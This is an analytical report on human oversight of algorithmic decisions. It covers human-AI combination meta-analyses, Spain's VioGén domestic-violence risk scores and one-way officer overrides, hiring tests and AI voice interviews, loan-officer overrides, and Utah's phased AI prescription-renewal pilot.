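Experiments in other fields give little reason to expect that a judge with a risk score will generally outperform both the judge alone and the score alone, as supporters of judicial discretion hope. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled results from over 100 experiments, found that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations scored 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower) on Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples.

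An average does not show how often a combination outperforms both people and AI working alone. Combining the two improved performance when people were better than the AI, but worsened it when the AI was better. The comparison is also demanding because researchers choose the better performer after seeing the results, so luck can make that performer look slightly stronger than it is.

The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects, almost all from different studies.

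| Combination of person and AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Better of person and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the later analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone. The other effects could show whether people improved with AI, but not whether they improved on the AI's own performance. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the AI agents could have affected the estimates.

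Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This exploratory finding may reflect other differences between the studies, but it fits the fact-checking experiment in which dividing the cases worked better than giving people advice on all of them. Courts have less room to divide the work because a judge has to decide every case. They could still vary when the judge sees a recommendation, as the Dane County researchers tried to do, although the gain there was small.

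## Spain's VioGén: police officers and domestic-violence risk scores

Unlike judges, who can depart from a pretrial risk score in either direction, Spanish police officers may raise but not lower the risk level they receive for a woman reporting domestic violence. The level comes from VioGén, a system the Interior Ministry launched in 2007 and police use everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) contains the current rules and counts more than 7.1 million assessments and over 831,500 women since the launch.

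### From questionnaire to protection

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form about the couple. The officer should check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and then mark each risk indicator as present, absent or not known. The 2019 form had 35 indicators, including weapons, threats and jealousy. The officer must complete an assessment before the woman leaves the station, but can redo it for up to 72 hours. The final assessment goes to the judge and prosecutor.

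The software adds up the weights of the indicators present and compares the total with fixed cut-offs. *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an external audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, gives the cut-offs for the form police used before 2019. A total above 21.9 meant medium risk, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme.

Each level now brings compulsory police measures and a deadline for the next assessment.

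| Level | Examples of police measures | Next assessment if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Contact by phone or in person, safety advice | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional checks at her home and workplace | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
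| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

This schedule starts after a first follow-up. At medium risk or above, that follow-up takes place once a judge has ruled on protection, and no more than 15 days after the initial assessment. Officers use a second form for follow-ups, but return to the first form if the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaks a court order.

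In 2021, 12.9% of active cases were classified as medium risk or above, 41.8% as low risk, and 45.3% as "not appreciated", meaning that the system had detected no particular risk.

The developers of the pre-2019 form chose its cut-offs partly to match the protection that police could provide, so an officer could agree with the tool's estimate of the danger a woman faced and still think she needed more protection. The number of women rated at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021, so Eticas goes too far in concluding that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" ratings as the budget allows.

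### The 2019 and 2025 revisions

In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, the H-scale, which estimates the risk of homicide. A high result can raise the overall level automatically and mark the case as "of special relevance" for the judge and prosecutor. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled with the new form (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, 2020).

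The protocol for the latest version, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. It replaced six earlier instructions and removed the "not appreciated" risk level, leaving the four in the table. The ministry acknowledges that the old label was a poor fit, since some of the women given it later suffered serious assaults. The protocol also requires at least a week between the first assessment and the first follow-up for special-relevance cases at medium or high risk, to prevent the level from falling sharply at a critical time.

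### What a one-way override does

Officers may raise the risk level after any completed assessment if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover and believe the woman needs better protection. At follow-ups, they can also consider information that other institutions have entered. The clauses that give officers this power do not require them to give a written reason. Eticas recommended that officers justify the level in writing whether or not they change it.

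In practice, officers can override the system's risk level only to raise it, although the ministry says they make the final decision whether or not they agree with the system. An officer who thinks the level is too high can still reconsider a doubtful answer and run the form again. If that lowers the level, the officer has in effect overridden the system, but the change would not appear in a count of overrides.

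A one-way rule affects two kinds of error: missed danger, where a woman gets a low level and is attacked again, and unnecessary protection, where she gets a higher level but would have been safe without it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women would be attacked again without extra protection. The tool gives 200 women a medium level or above, including 60 of those 100. Officers think 50 of the low levels should be higher and are right about 10. They also think 50 of the higher levels should be low and are right about 45.

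| Rule | Missed dangers | Unnecessary protection | Total errors | Harm if a missed danger counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 40 | 140 | 180 | 540 |
| Officers may only raise | 30 | 180 | 210 | 480 |
| Officers may raise or lower | 35 | 135 | 170 | 485 |

Raising risk levels can only reduce the number of missed dangers and only increase the amount of unnecessary protection. In the example, only a fifth of the raises are right, so total errors increase. The raises are still worthwhile at the ten-to-one weighting, which requires only one in eleven to be right. Allowing officers to lower levels would result in the fewest errors but slightly more harm, because five of the women whose level they lowered would be attacked.

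The rule is therefore reasonable if missed dangers are much worse than unnecessary protection and officers have time to protect everyone. If they don't, hours spent protecting a woman who is safe may leave less time for a woman in danger. The rule also doesn't help officers notice when a low risk level is wrong.

### Where the 95% comes from

Eticas reports in its audit that officers keep VioGén's automatic risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the ministry's data and took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, though it is often treated as the audit's own finding. AlgorithmWatch had already cited a 2014 study for the same figure. Neither Eticas nor AlgorithmWatch gives the years the data cover, but the data cannot extend past 2014. The figure therefore predates the homicide scale and the 2025 protocol, so it cannot be taken as the current rate.

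Eticas also says at one point that 95% of officers decided not to change the level, which is different from saying that officers kept the level in 95% of cases. If they kept it in 95% of cases, every officer might raise the level in one case in twenty, or a few might raise it often while the rest never do.

The agreement rate is inflated because officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. When an officer thinks a level is too high, the case is still recorded as agreement. Extreme levels can't be raised either, so those cases always count as agreement. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could depart from recommendations in both directions and overrode 18% of them, but the two rates are not comparable.

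A 5% override rate may also be substantial, because only 5.8% of active cases were at medium risk or above in 2015. If officers were raising 5% of assessments at that time, those raises could account for a large share of that group, or for almost none of it if most went from "not appreciated" to low. The published figure does not show which. It also leaves out extra protection, which officers can add under the current rules without changing the risk level.

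### Trust or lack of independent judgement

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an English summary of the audit, concludes from the 95% that the decision is being left to an algorithm. The full report adds, citing another author but giving no figures, that officers accept the automatic level more often when they are busy. It also reports that only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitor cases specialise in this kind of violence. An officer without that training may not know which signs should outweigh the score. Officers may also be reluctant to raise a level because doing so commits colleagues to extra work.

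However, officers might be keeping 95% of risk levels because most are sensible. Officers answer the form's questions themselves, so the result will often match what they already think. The form also covers many of the facts an experienced investigator would ask about, and officers are supposed to raise the level only for signs it leaves out, which may be uncommon. For a non-specialist, following a tested scale may well be safer than improvising.

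The evidence on accuracy partly supports this second reading. According to AlgorithmWatch, a 2017 study by López Ossorio and colleagues found that VioGén's area under the curve was between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again than to one who is not, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The tool does better than that, but at the lower figure it ranks about a third of such pairs wrongly. The ministry's 2019 revision also moved many cases to a higher risk level, which suggests that some of the levels officers had been accepting were too low.

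The officer and the tool can also make the same mistake, because both depend on the same interview with the woman. If she forgets to mention a threat, neither will have that information. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the form. Several had answered the questions in shock, just after an assault, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Eticas reached the women through a survivors' network, and they are not a representative sample.

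As with the radiologists, recording officers' own risk levels before they see the software's score would help to distinguish trust from deference. The one-way rule would make this unusually safe, because police could apply whichever level was higher. Suppose officers would raise 5% of levels after seeing the score. If they had independently chosen a higher level in 6% of cases, they would rarely be changing their minds after seeing the score. If they had done so in 20%, they would be giving up a higher level in about 15% of cases.

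A blind review by specialists could then show whether the officers' first answers were better. Later assaults are a poorer test, because if a woman suffers no further violence after an officer raises her risk level, the raise may have been unnecessary or it may have protected her. Comparing override rates by officers' training and workload would also help. If specialist officers raised far more levels than other officers did on similar cases, the others would probably be missing some risks.

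None of these comparisons has been published. According to a New York Times investigation reposted by the AI Incident Database, the government has not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

### Women killed after a low rating

Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband to police in Madrid in 2022. An officer answered the 35 questions, VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband was released after a night in custody and killed her seven weeks later. In 2018, a mother in Castellón had asked a judge to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because VioGén had rated the risk as low. Seven months later, her husband killed both girls.

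Cases like these show that low ratings can be disastrously wrong, but not how often they are. The closest thing to a count is a leaked judicial document that the newspaper El Mundo published in 2014. AlgorithmWatch reports that the document covered 15 women killed that year who had previously reported their attacker, and that 14 of them had a risk rating of low or "not appreciated".

Of the women killed, 93.3% had one of those two ratings, compared with 94.2% of all active cases in 2015, the nearest year in the Eticas table. On these numbers, the ratings barely distinguished the women who would be killed from the other active cases.

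Even if the tool worked fairly well, a large share of the women killed would have low ratings, because so many women get them. Suppose police rate 380,000 women low, with a 1 in 20,000 risk of being killed, and another 20,000 higher, with a 1 in 2,000 risk. The second group faces ten times the risk, yet 19 of the 29 women killed have low ratings. At those risks, however, 14 or more of 15 women killed would have low ratings less than 2% of the time. The leaked figures therefore suggest that the tool of that period was poor at identifying lethal danger, unless police protection was preventing many killings at the higher levels. Fifteen deaths are too few to settle this, and the ministry has since revised the form.

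Eticas gives a larger count, based on court protection orders. It examined 475 killings between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén and found that 126 of the women had previously gone to the police. Of these, 71 had no protection order and 55 had one. Eticas treats the 71 as cases that VioGén had rated low or "not appreciated". However, the records don't show VioGén's ratings, and a judge can refuse an order despite a high rating or grant one despite a low rating. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect the whole system, including judges.

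The same problem affects its claim that VioGén gave lower ratings to women without children. Six of the 21 childless women had a protection order, compared with 48 of the 100 mothers. This is a difference in court orders rather than VioGén ratings, and with so few childless women it could be due to chance.

By 2019 VioGén had registered 577,907 cases, so the 126 deaths are roughly one per 4,600 cases. López Ossorio puts the probability of being killed after making a report at about 1 in 10,000. The figures may differ because one woman can make several reports. Nearly three quarters of the 475 women had never gone to the police, so changing the score or the override rule could not have helped them.

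### The ministry's reply

The ministry mainly answers its critics by saying that VioGén only advises officers, who make the decisions. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' manual, *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020), describes an assessment as a probabilistic estimate to help the professional, not a prediction. The 2025 protocol adds that the system does not use machine learning. These points describe the officer's formal role correctly, but they don't show whether officers form their own view.

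Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who has advised VioGén from the beginning, argues that people should judge it by how well it predicts new assaults, because killings are too rare. The developers' figures for the homicide scale, cited by Eticas, support his argument. The scale identified 84% of killings and correctly cleared 60% of other cases. If one woman in 10,000 would be killed, a scale that accurate would flag about 4,000 women and still miss her about one time in six. Police could not guard all 4,000 around the clock. Still, preventing deaths is one of the system's purposes, and AlgorithmWatch points out that the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, requires states to reduce the risk of death.

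The ministry's most concrete response has been to change the system. It abolished the "not appreciated" rating, so police no longer tell a woman who has just reported an assault that they see no particular risk. This also changes what the override rate measures, because officers can no longer override the tool by raising a woman's rating from "not appreciated" to low. If the ministry publishes a new agreement rate, it could be higher than 95% even if officers are no more willing to accept the tool's advice than before.

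## Hiring and lending: when staff depart from the score

Spanish police officers can override VioGén in only one direction, and no published figures show how often their overrides are right. Employers and lenders usually let staff depart from a score in either direction, and they eventually learn how long a new employee stayed or whether a borrower repaid. They seldom learn anything about the people they turned down, so the evidence has the same gap as the evidence on bail.

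### A job test with three colours

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers do not name the job but compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. Turnover was a constant problem for the firms, which paid for several weeks of initial training. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

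Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. The test's vendor had compared earlier answers with workers' later performance, and its algorithm used the correlations it found to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% of applicants were rated green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged their HR managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

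The test reached different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires made with and without it. Across nearly 266,000 hires, workers chosen with the test stayed about 25% longer, after allowing for differences between locations and hiring dates. Firms that buy a test probably expect it to suit them, so other employers might gain less.

### Counting exceptions

A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. Each applicant passed over counts separately, and the total is then compared with the largest number of exceptions possible for the same applicants and number of jobs:

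exception rate = (yellow hires × unhired greens + red hires × unhired greens and yellows) / largest possible total

Suppose a manager has three jobs to fill and ten applicants, five rated green, three yellow and two red, and hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow hire passed over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring both reds and a yellow would have produced the most exceptions, 19, because each red would have passed over seven better-rated applicants and the yellow would have passed over five. The exception rate is therefore 3/19, or 16%, although a third of the hires went against the colours.

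The average rate was 22%. A manager who ignored the colours would have a rate of only about 32% in a large pool with the average mix of colours and the average hiring rate of 19%. On this scale, the average manager was closer to ignoring the test than to following it strictly.

### Why more exceptions went with shorter stays

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points) was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test also lengthened stays less at locations with more exceptions, by about 26% at a location with the average exception rate but only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

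A manager may make an exception because they know something the test missed, such as how the applicant came across at interview. They may also be biased or overconfident about their ability to judge people. The managers who made the most exceptions hired worse workers. If private knowledge explained all the exceptions, these managers would have been the best informed and should have hired better workers, so Hoffman and colleagues conclude that bias or mistakes also played a part. Some individual exceptions could still have been right.

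The green applicants may have been unusually weak in some months, so a yellow hire who left early could still have been better than any green available, and only the manager would have known. To test this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who were hired from the same pool in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The results for red hires were clearer, with passed-over greens staying about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

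These figures are evidence against the claim that managers override the score because they know something it misses, but they don't disprove it. The passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may have been the best of those the manager first rejected, and the others have no employment record to compare.

The data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have made an exception. The pattern held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened. They also checked whether managers were choosing faster workers who would leave sooner. Among the hires whose hourly output they knew, about a quarter of the total, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive staff.

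People did this simple work alone, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them. Someone hiring an engineer for their own team may know much more that a test cannot measure.

### An AI that interviews but gives no rating

The colour showed managers whom to prefer, but a tool can also change what staff know about an applicant and leave the judgement to them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested such a tool with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The 67,056 eligible applications were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

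The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, and could adapt its follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer a job. The AI told applicants at the start of the call that a human would make this decision.

| | AI interview | Human interview |
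|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

With AI interviews, offers rose by 12% in relative terms, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The retention figure covers all applicants, including those who never got an offer. Among people who started the job, about 82% were still there a month later in both groups, so AI interviews produced more employees who lasted a month because more people started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% retention advantage among candidates who accepted an offer and started work, but the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including some who never started.

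This was still a good result for PSG. If recruiters had lowered their standards, more of the new employees would probably have left within the month. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, adds that hired workers' productivity did not fall. The recruitment review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

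### How uniform the interviews became

The 2026 version describes the AI's interviews as more structured and consistent, but still responsive to each applicant. According to *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about the January 2026 version, the AI covered topics in a more regular order (a correlation of 0.53, against 0.33 for human recruiters) and asked questions closer to the guide (a similarity of 0.59, against 0.43).

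The interviews varied more in how many topics they covered. In the 2025 version, half of the AI interviews covered at least 10 topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But the AI interviews averaged 6.8 topics, so the other half must have averaged fewer than four. Some of those calls failed early because the applicant refused to talk to an AI (5% of AI interviews) or the system broke down (7%).

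Human recruiters also deliberately ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the job. The AI ended about 7% of its interviews for such reasons. Part of the rise in offers may therefore have come from borderline applicants getting a full interview. For those applicants, the AI changed who made the first decision as well as what the recruiter learned.

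Recruiters relied less on the AI's interviews than on their own. Among applicants who came in person, a one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter had done the interview, but only about 4 points when the AI had. After adjusting for recruiter, job and other differences, the gap narrowed to 10 points versus 7. Recruiters gave the language test more weight when the AI had done the interview. In a later survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality, which may help explain why they relied on them less. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews.

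AI interviews gave recruiters more consistent evidence, but recruiters still differed in how many offers they made. Those who made many offers after human interviews also tended to make many after AI interviews (a correlation of 0.87 among 61 recruiters). Some of this variation comes from differences in local applicants and jobs. If the rest comes from some recruiters being stricter than others, a better interview will not remove it.

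### Standardising evidence and recommending a decision

The AI gave PSG's recruiters no recommendation to override, so the experiment has no agreement rate. Its results had to come from comparing what happened to the two groups of applicants. Recruiters also couldn't copy a wrong recommendation, but a poor interview guide could still mislead them by omitting an important topic for everyone.

Many products combine evidence with a judgement about it. In the *Better Together* (2025) experiments, an AI interviewed candidates and wrote a report summarising their skills. Such a summary is partly a recommendation, because the software selects which answers to emphasise. The first experiment kept the candidates the same and varied whether recruiters saw the report, so a different mix of candidates could not explain any change in decisions. Only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed the interview,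 so an employer that required one would have lost most of its applicants before a recruiter compared them.

### West Monroe's parallel comparison

The consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing its manual selection of candidates with the results of an AI candidate-search tool from the recruiting platform Gem. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* reports that the tool left out people whom human reviewers preferred. West Monroe then worked with Gem to adjust the algorithm to match the consultancy's standards, and it now runs similar tests twice a year.

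The six-month comparison was more careful than a sales demonstration would have been. It found a real difference between the reviewers and the tool, but it could not show which was right. IT Brew does not report an agreement rate or whether the reviewers' favourites turned out to be better employees than the tool's.

The comparison also has to cover individual candidates. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), a test of language models on constructed résumés, found that two screening procedures could pass similar numbers of applications but not the same ones. Some of the choices did not recur when the researchers ran the same procedure again. A company that compared only pass rates would have missed both problems.

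### What a company loses by matching past choices

Suppose recruiters and a tool each pick 100 people from the same list, and 60 of each 100 would do the job well. They agree on 50 people, 40 of them good. Each has therefore found 20 good candidates the other missed, and together they have found 80. If the company adjusts the tool until it picks the same 100 people as the recruiters, they agree on all 100, but the tool's list still has only 60 good candidates, and the two together no longer find the 20 that only the tool had picked.

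The company also can't use its next comparison to tell whether the tool or the recruiters are choosing well. It adjusted the tool to agree with the recruiters, so the agreement rate will be high regardless.

It is sensible to adjust the tool when it lacks facts that recruiters may know, such as that a role requires a licence or that a job title means something unusual at their company. Without that information, it will pick unsuitable people. Correcting such facts is different from training the tool to reproduce every preference. For the remaining disagreements, the company could interview some candidates whom only the tool chose, without telling the interviewers how they were chosen, and follow up those it hires. The developers of the three-colour test used workers' later performance as their target, so the test could improve on managers' choices, although that target leaves out everyone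 the firms never hired.

Tuning the tool to each employer's standards could also make its mistakes less uniform across the market. IT Brew describes a study of 4 million applications in which people who applied for several jobs screened by the same vendor's algorithm were more likely to be rejected everywhere than if the decisions had been independent. If five employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 3% of people who apply to all five are rejected by all of them. That share rises to 50% if the employers use an identical tool with identical settings.

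*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of research by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, describes a study of small loans in which human evaluators favoured women. Models trained on the resulting records were less biased than the evaluators, even without any adjustment for fairness, and removing the human bias from the records could make the models fairer still. But these models predicted whether borrowers would default, whereas a model trained to match the evaluators' decisions would have their bias built into its target.

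### Loan officers who decide first

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on overrides in lending. Each evaluator made an independent decision on a loan application, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

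The final decisions were better than those of either the people or the algorithm alone. Combinations of people and AI usually don't outperform both, as the pooled experiments in the section on judges showed. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

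The evaluators' overrides reduced wrongful rejections, in which a lender turns away someone who would have repaid, without significantly increasing wrongful approvals, in which the borrower defaults. Defaults may still have risen somewhat. ASU News gives no figures for either kind of mistake, so its article doesn't show how many good borrowers got loans because of the overrides.

Contradictions between an algorithm's recommendation and the reasons listed for it made evaluators more likely to disagree, and more likely to be right when they did. For example, a model might recommend rejection while listing a long record of punctual repayment among its main reasons. A general difference between how the evaluator and the algorithm made decisions also led to more disagreement, but not to better results.

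Lu told ASU News that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not substantially change how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more effective. A bank that monitored only its override rate would have largely missed this improvement. Lu's research summary, unlike the news article, adds that disclosing the reasons helped when evaluators had rich information about the applicant, but reduced the benefit of evaluators and the algorithm working together when they had little. An evaluator who knows few other facts may have no good way to check an explanation.

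ASU News introduces the study by saying that loan officers did better when "encouraged" to evaluate the AI critically. The experiment varied what the officers could see, so it doesn't show that telling staff to be sceptical would have the same effect.

### When a loan officer adds something

Other lending studies suggest that a bank should not simply send its hardest cases to people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with car loans in which an algorithmic process earned 10.2% higher profits than a human one and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come from more complex or riskier ones. The experiment did not test people who could override an algorithm.

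In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied loan officers working with AI recommendations at a company that lends to small businesses. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used "soft" information, which is hard to record in a database, such as an impression of how well an owner runs the shop. They added less when they were tired, disliked algorithms or had interests that conflicted with the lender's. Soft information was worth more when the lender judged officers on the number and quality of the loans they approved.

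Soft information may also lose value as applicants use AI themselves. Lu's summary describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications while researchers varied the share written with a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, and defaults did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications became too alike to be informative, and evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. An officer who overrides a score because of a persuasive letter should probably check the facts in it.

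### Rules for overrides

Lu advises banks to define who has authority to decide, set rules for when staff may override a recommendation, and regularly review how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. The loan experiment did not compare override rules, so this advice is a reasonable inference that still needs testing.

An organization could limit the number of overrides. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work in which capping managers' exceptions is sometimes the employer's best policy. A cap would prevent the excessive disagreement that harmed loan decisions, but it would also block good corrections once an officer reached it. The loan results fit better with a rule that lets an officer override the algorithm only after identifying a contradiction in its explanation or a verified fact that it lacked. The bank could later check which kinds of reason had led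 to better decisions.

That check should weigh mistakes by what they cost the lender. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $500, overriding rejections makes money only when more than five in six of those borrowers repay. The lender would still not know how many of the rejections its officers left alone were wrong. To find out, it would have to approve a small random sample of them and accept some extra defaults.

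## Utah's prescription renewals: reducing physician review in steps

Utah has agreed to a plan under which physicians gradually stop approving each of an AI's prescription renewals. In October 2025 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can grant companies temporary relief from state rules so that they can test AI, signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service. Doctronic's AI assesses whether patients should get more of a medicine they already take. At first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, the AI is no longer a decision-support tool, because it sends renewals to the pharmacy itself and physicians only check them afterwards.

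### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed that, for 12 months, it would not penalise Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals, provided the company keeps to the terms. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

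The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and excludes controlled substances. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds that the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not absolute, since the same memorandum proposes requiring recent blood tests for three drugs that reduce clotting and for the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot excludes drugs for pain management, but the signed list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several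 other painkillers.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

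The AI has to escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when the information conflicts (for example, if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose), or when the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Once physicians stop checking renewals in advance, only the patient and the pharmacist can stop a wrong one before the patient takes the medicine.

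### Three phases in the signed agreement

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement counts patients across all drugs together and requires physicians to review every decision in phase two. Sampling begins only in phase three. Press accounts contradict these terms. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the same rule. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases.

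The office has since changed the first rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The January press accounts therefore fit the current rule better than the one the parties signed. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase one.

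This is an improvement. Under the original rule, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been taking common blood-pressure drugs. The AI could then have sent renewals for blood thinners straight to pharmacies, with physicians checking them only afterwards, even though physicians had seen only a handful of such cases.

The agreement lists measures of the AI's performance but sets no pass mark for any of them. The phase one measures are the share of eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. As signed, the agreement's only fixed condition for leaving a phase is the number of patients.

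The state can still hold the pilot back, because Doctronic has to report its results and the office may end the agreement at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins, and according to the office's FAQ, the office must approve the move. But the signed agreement doesn't define consistent safety, so the office would set the standard after seeing the results.

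### The first five months

The office published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

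Combining these percentages into an overall agreement rate requires assuming that the physician would have renewed the prescription in each "overly cautious" escalation. A request for more information counts here as a decision not to renew yet. This is how 1,000 requests would divide up.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
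| AI escalates | 87 | 193 |

The AI and the physician agreed on 655 + 193 = 848 requests, or about 85%. They would have agreed on about 61% by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.61. The 91% agreement reported in most accounts is higher because it leaves out the escalations, where physicians disagreed with the AI more often. If some of the overly cautious cases also needed more information before renewal, overall agreement was higher than 85%.

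The two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. The AI sent 87 patients to a physician unnecessarily, which takes time. Without a physician's review, another 65 would have received a medicine before anyone had the information the physician wanted. Some of them would have been fine, since asking for a laboratory result does not mean the drug is dangerous.

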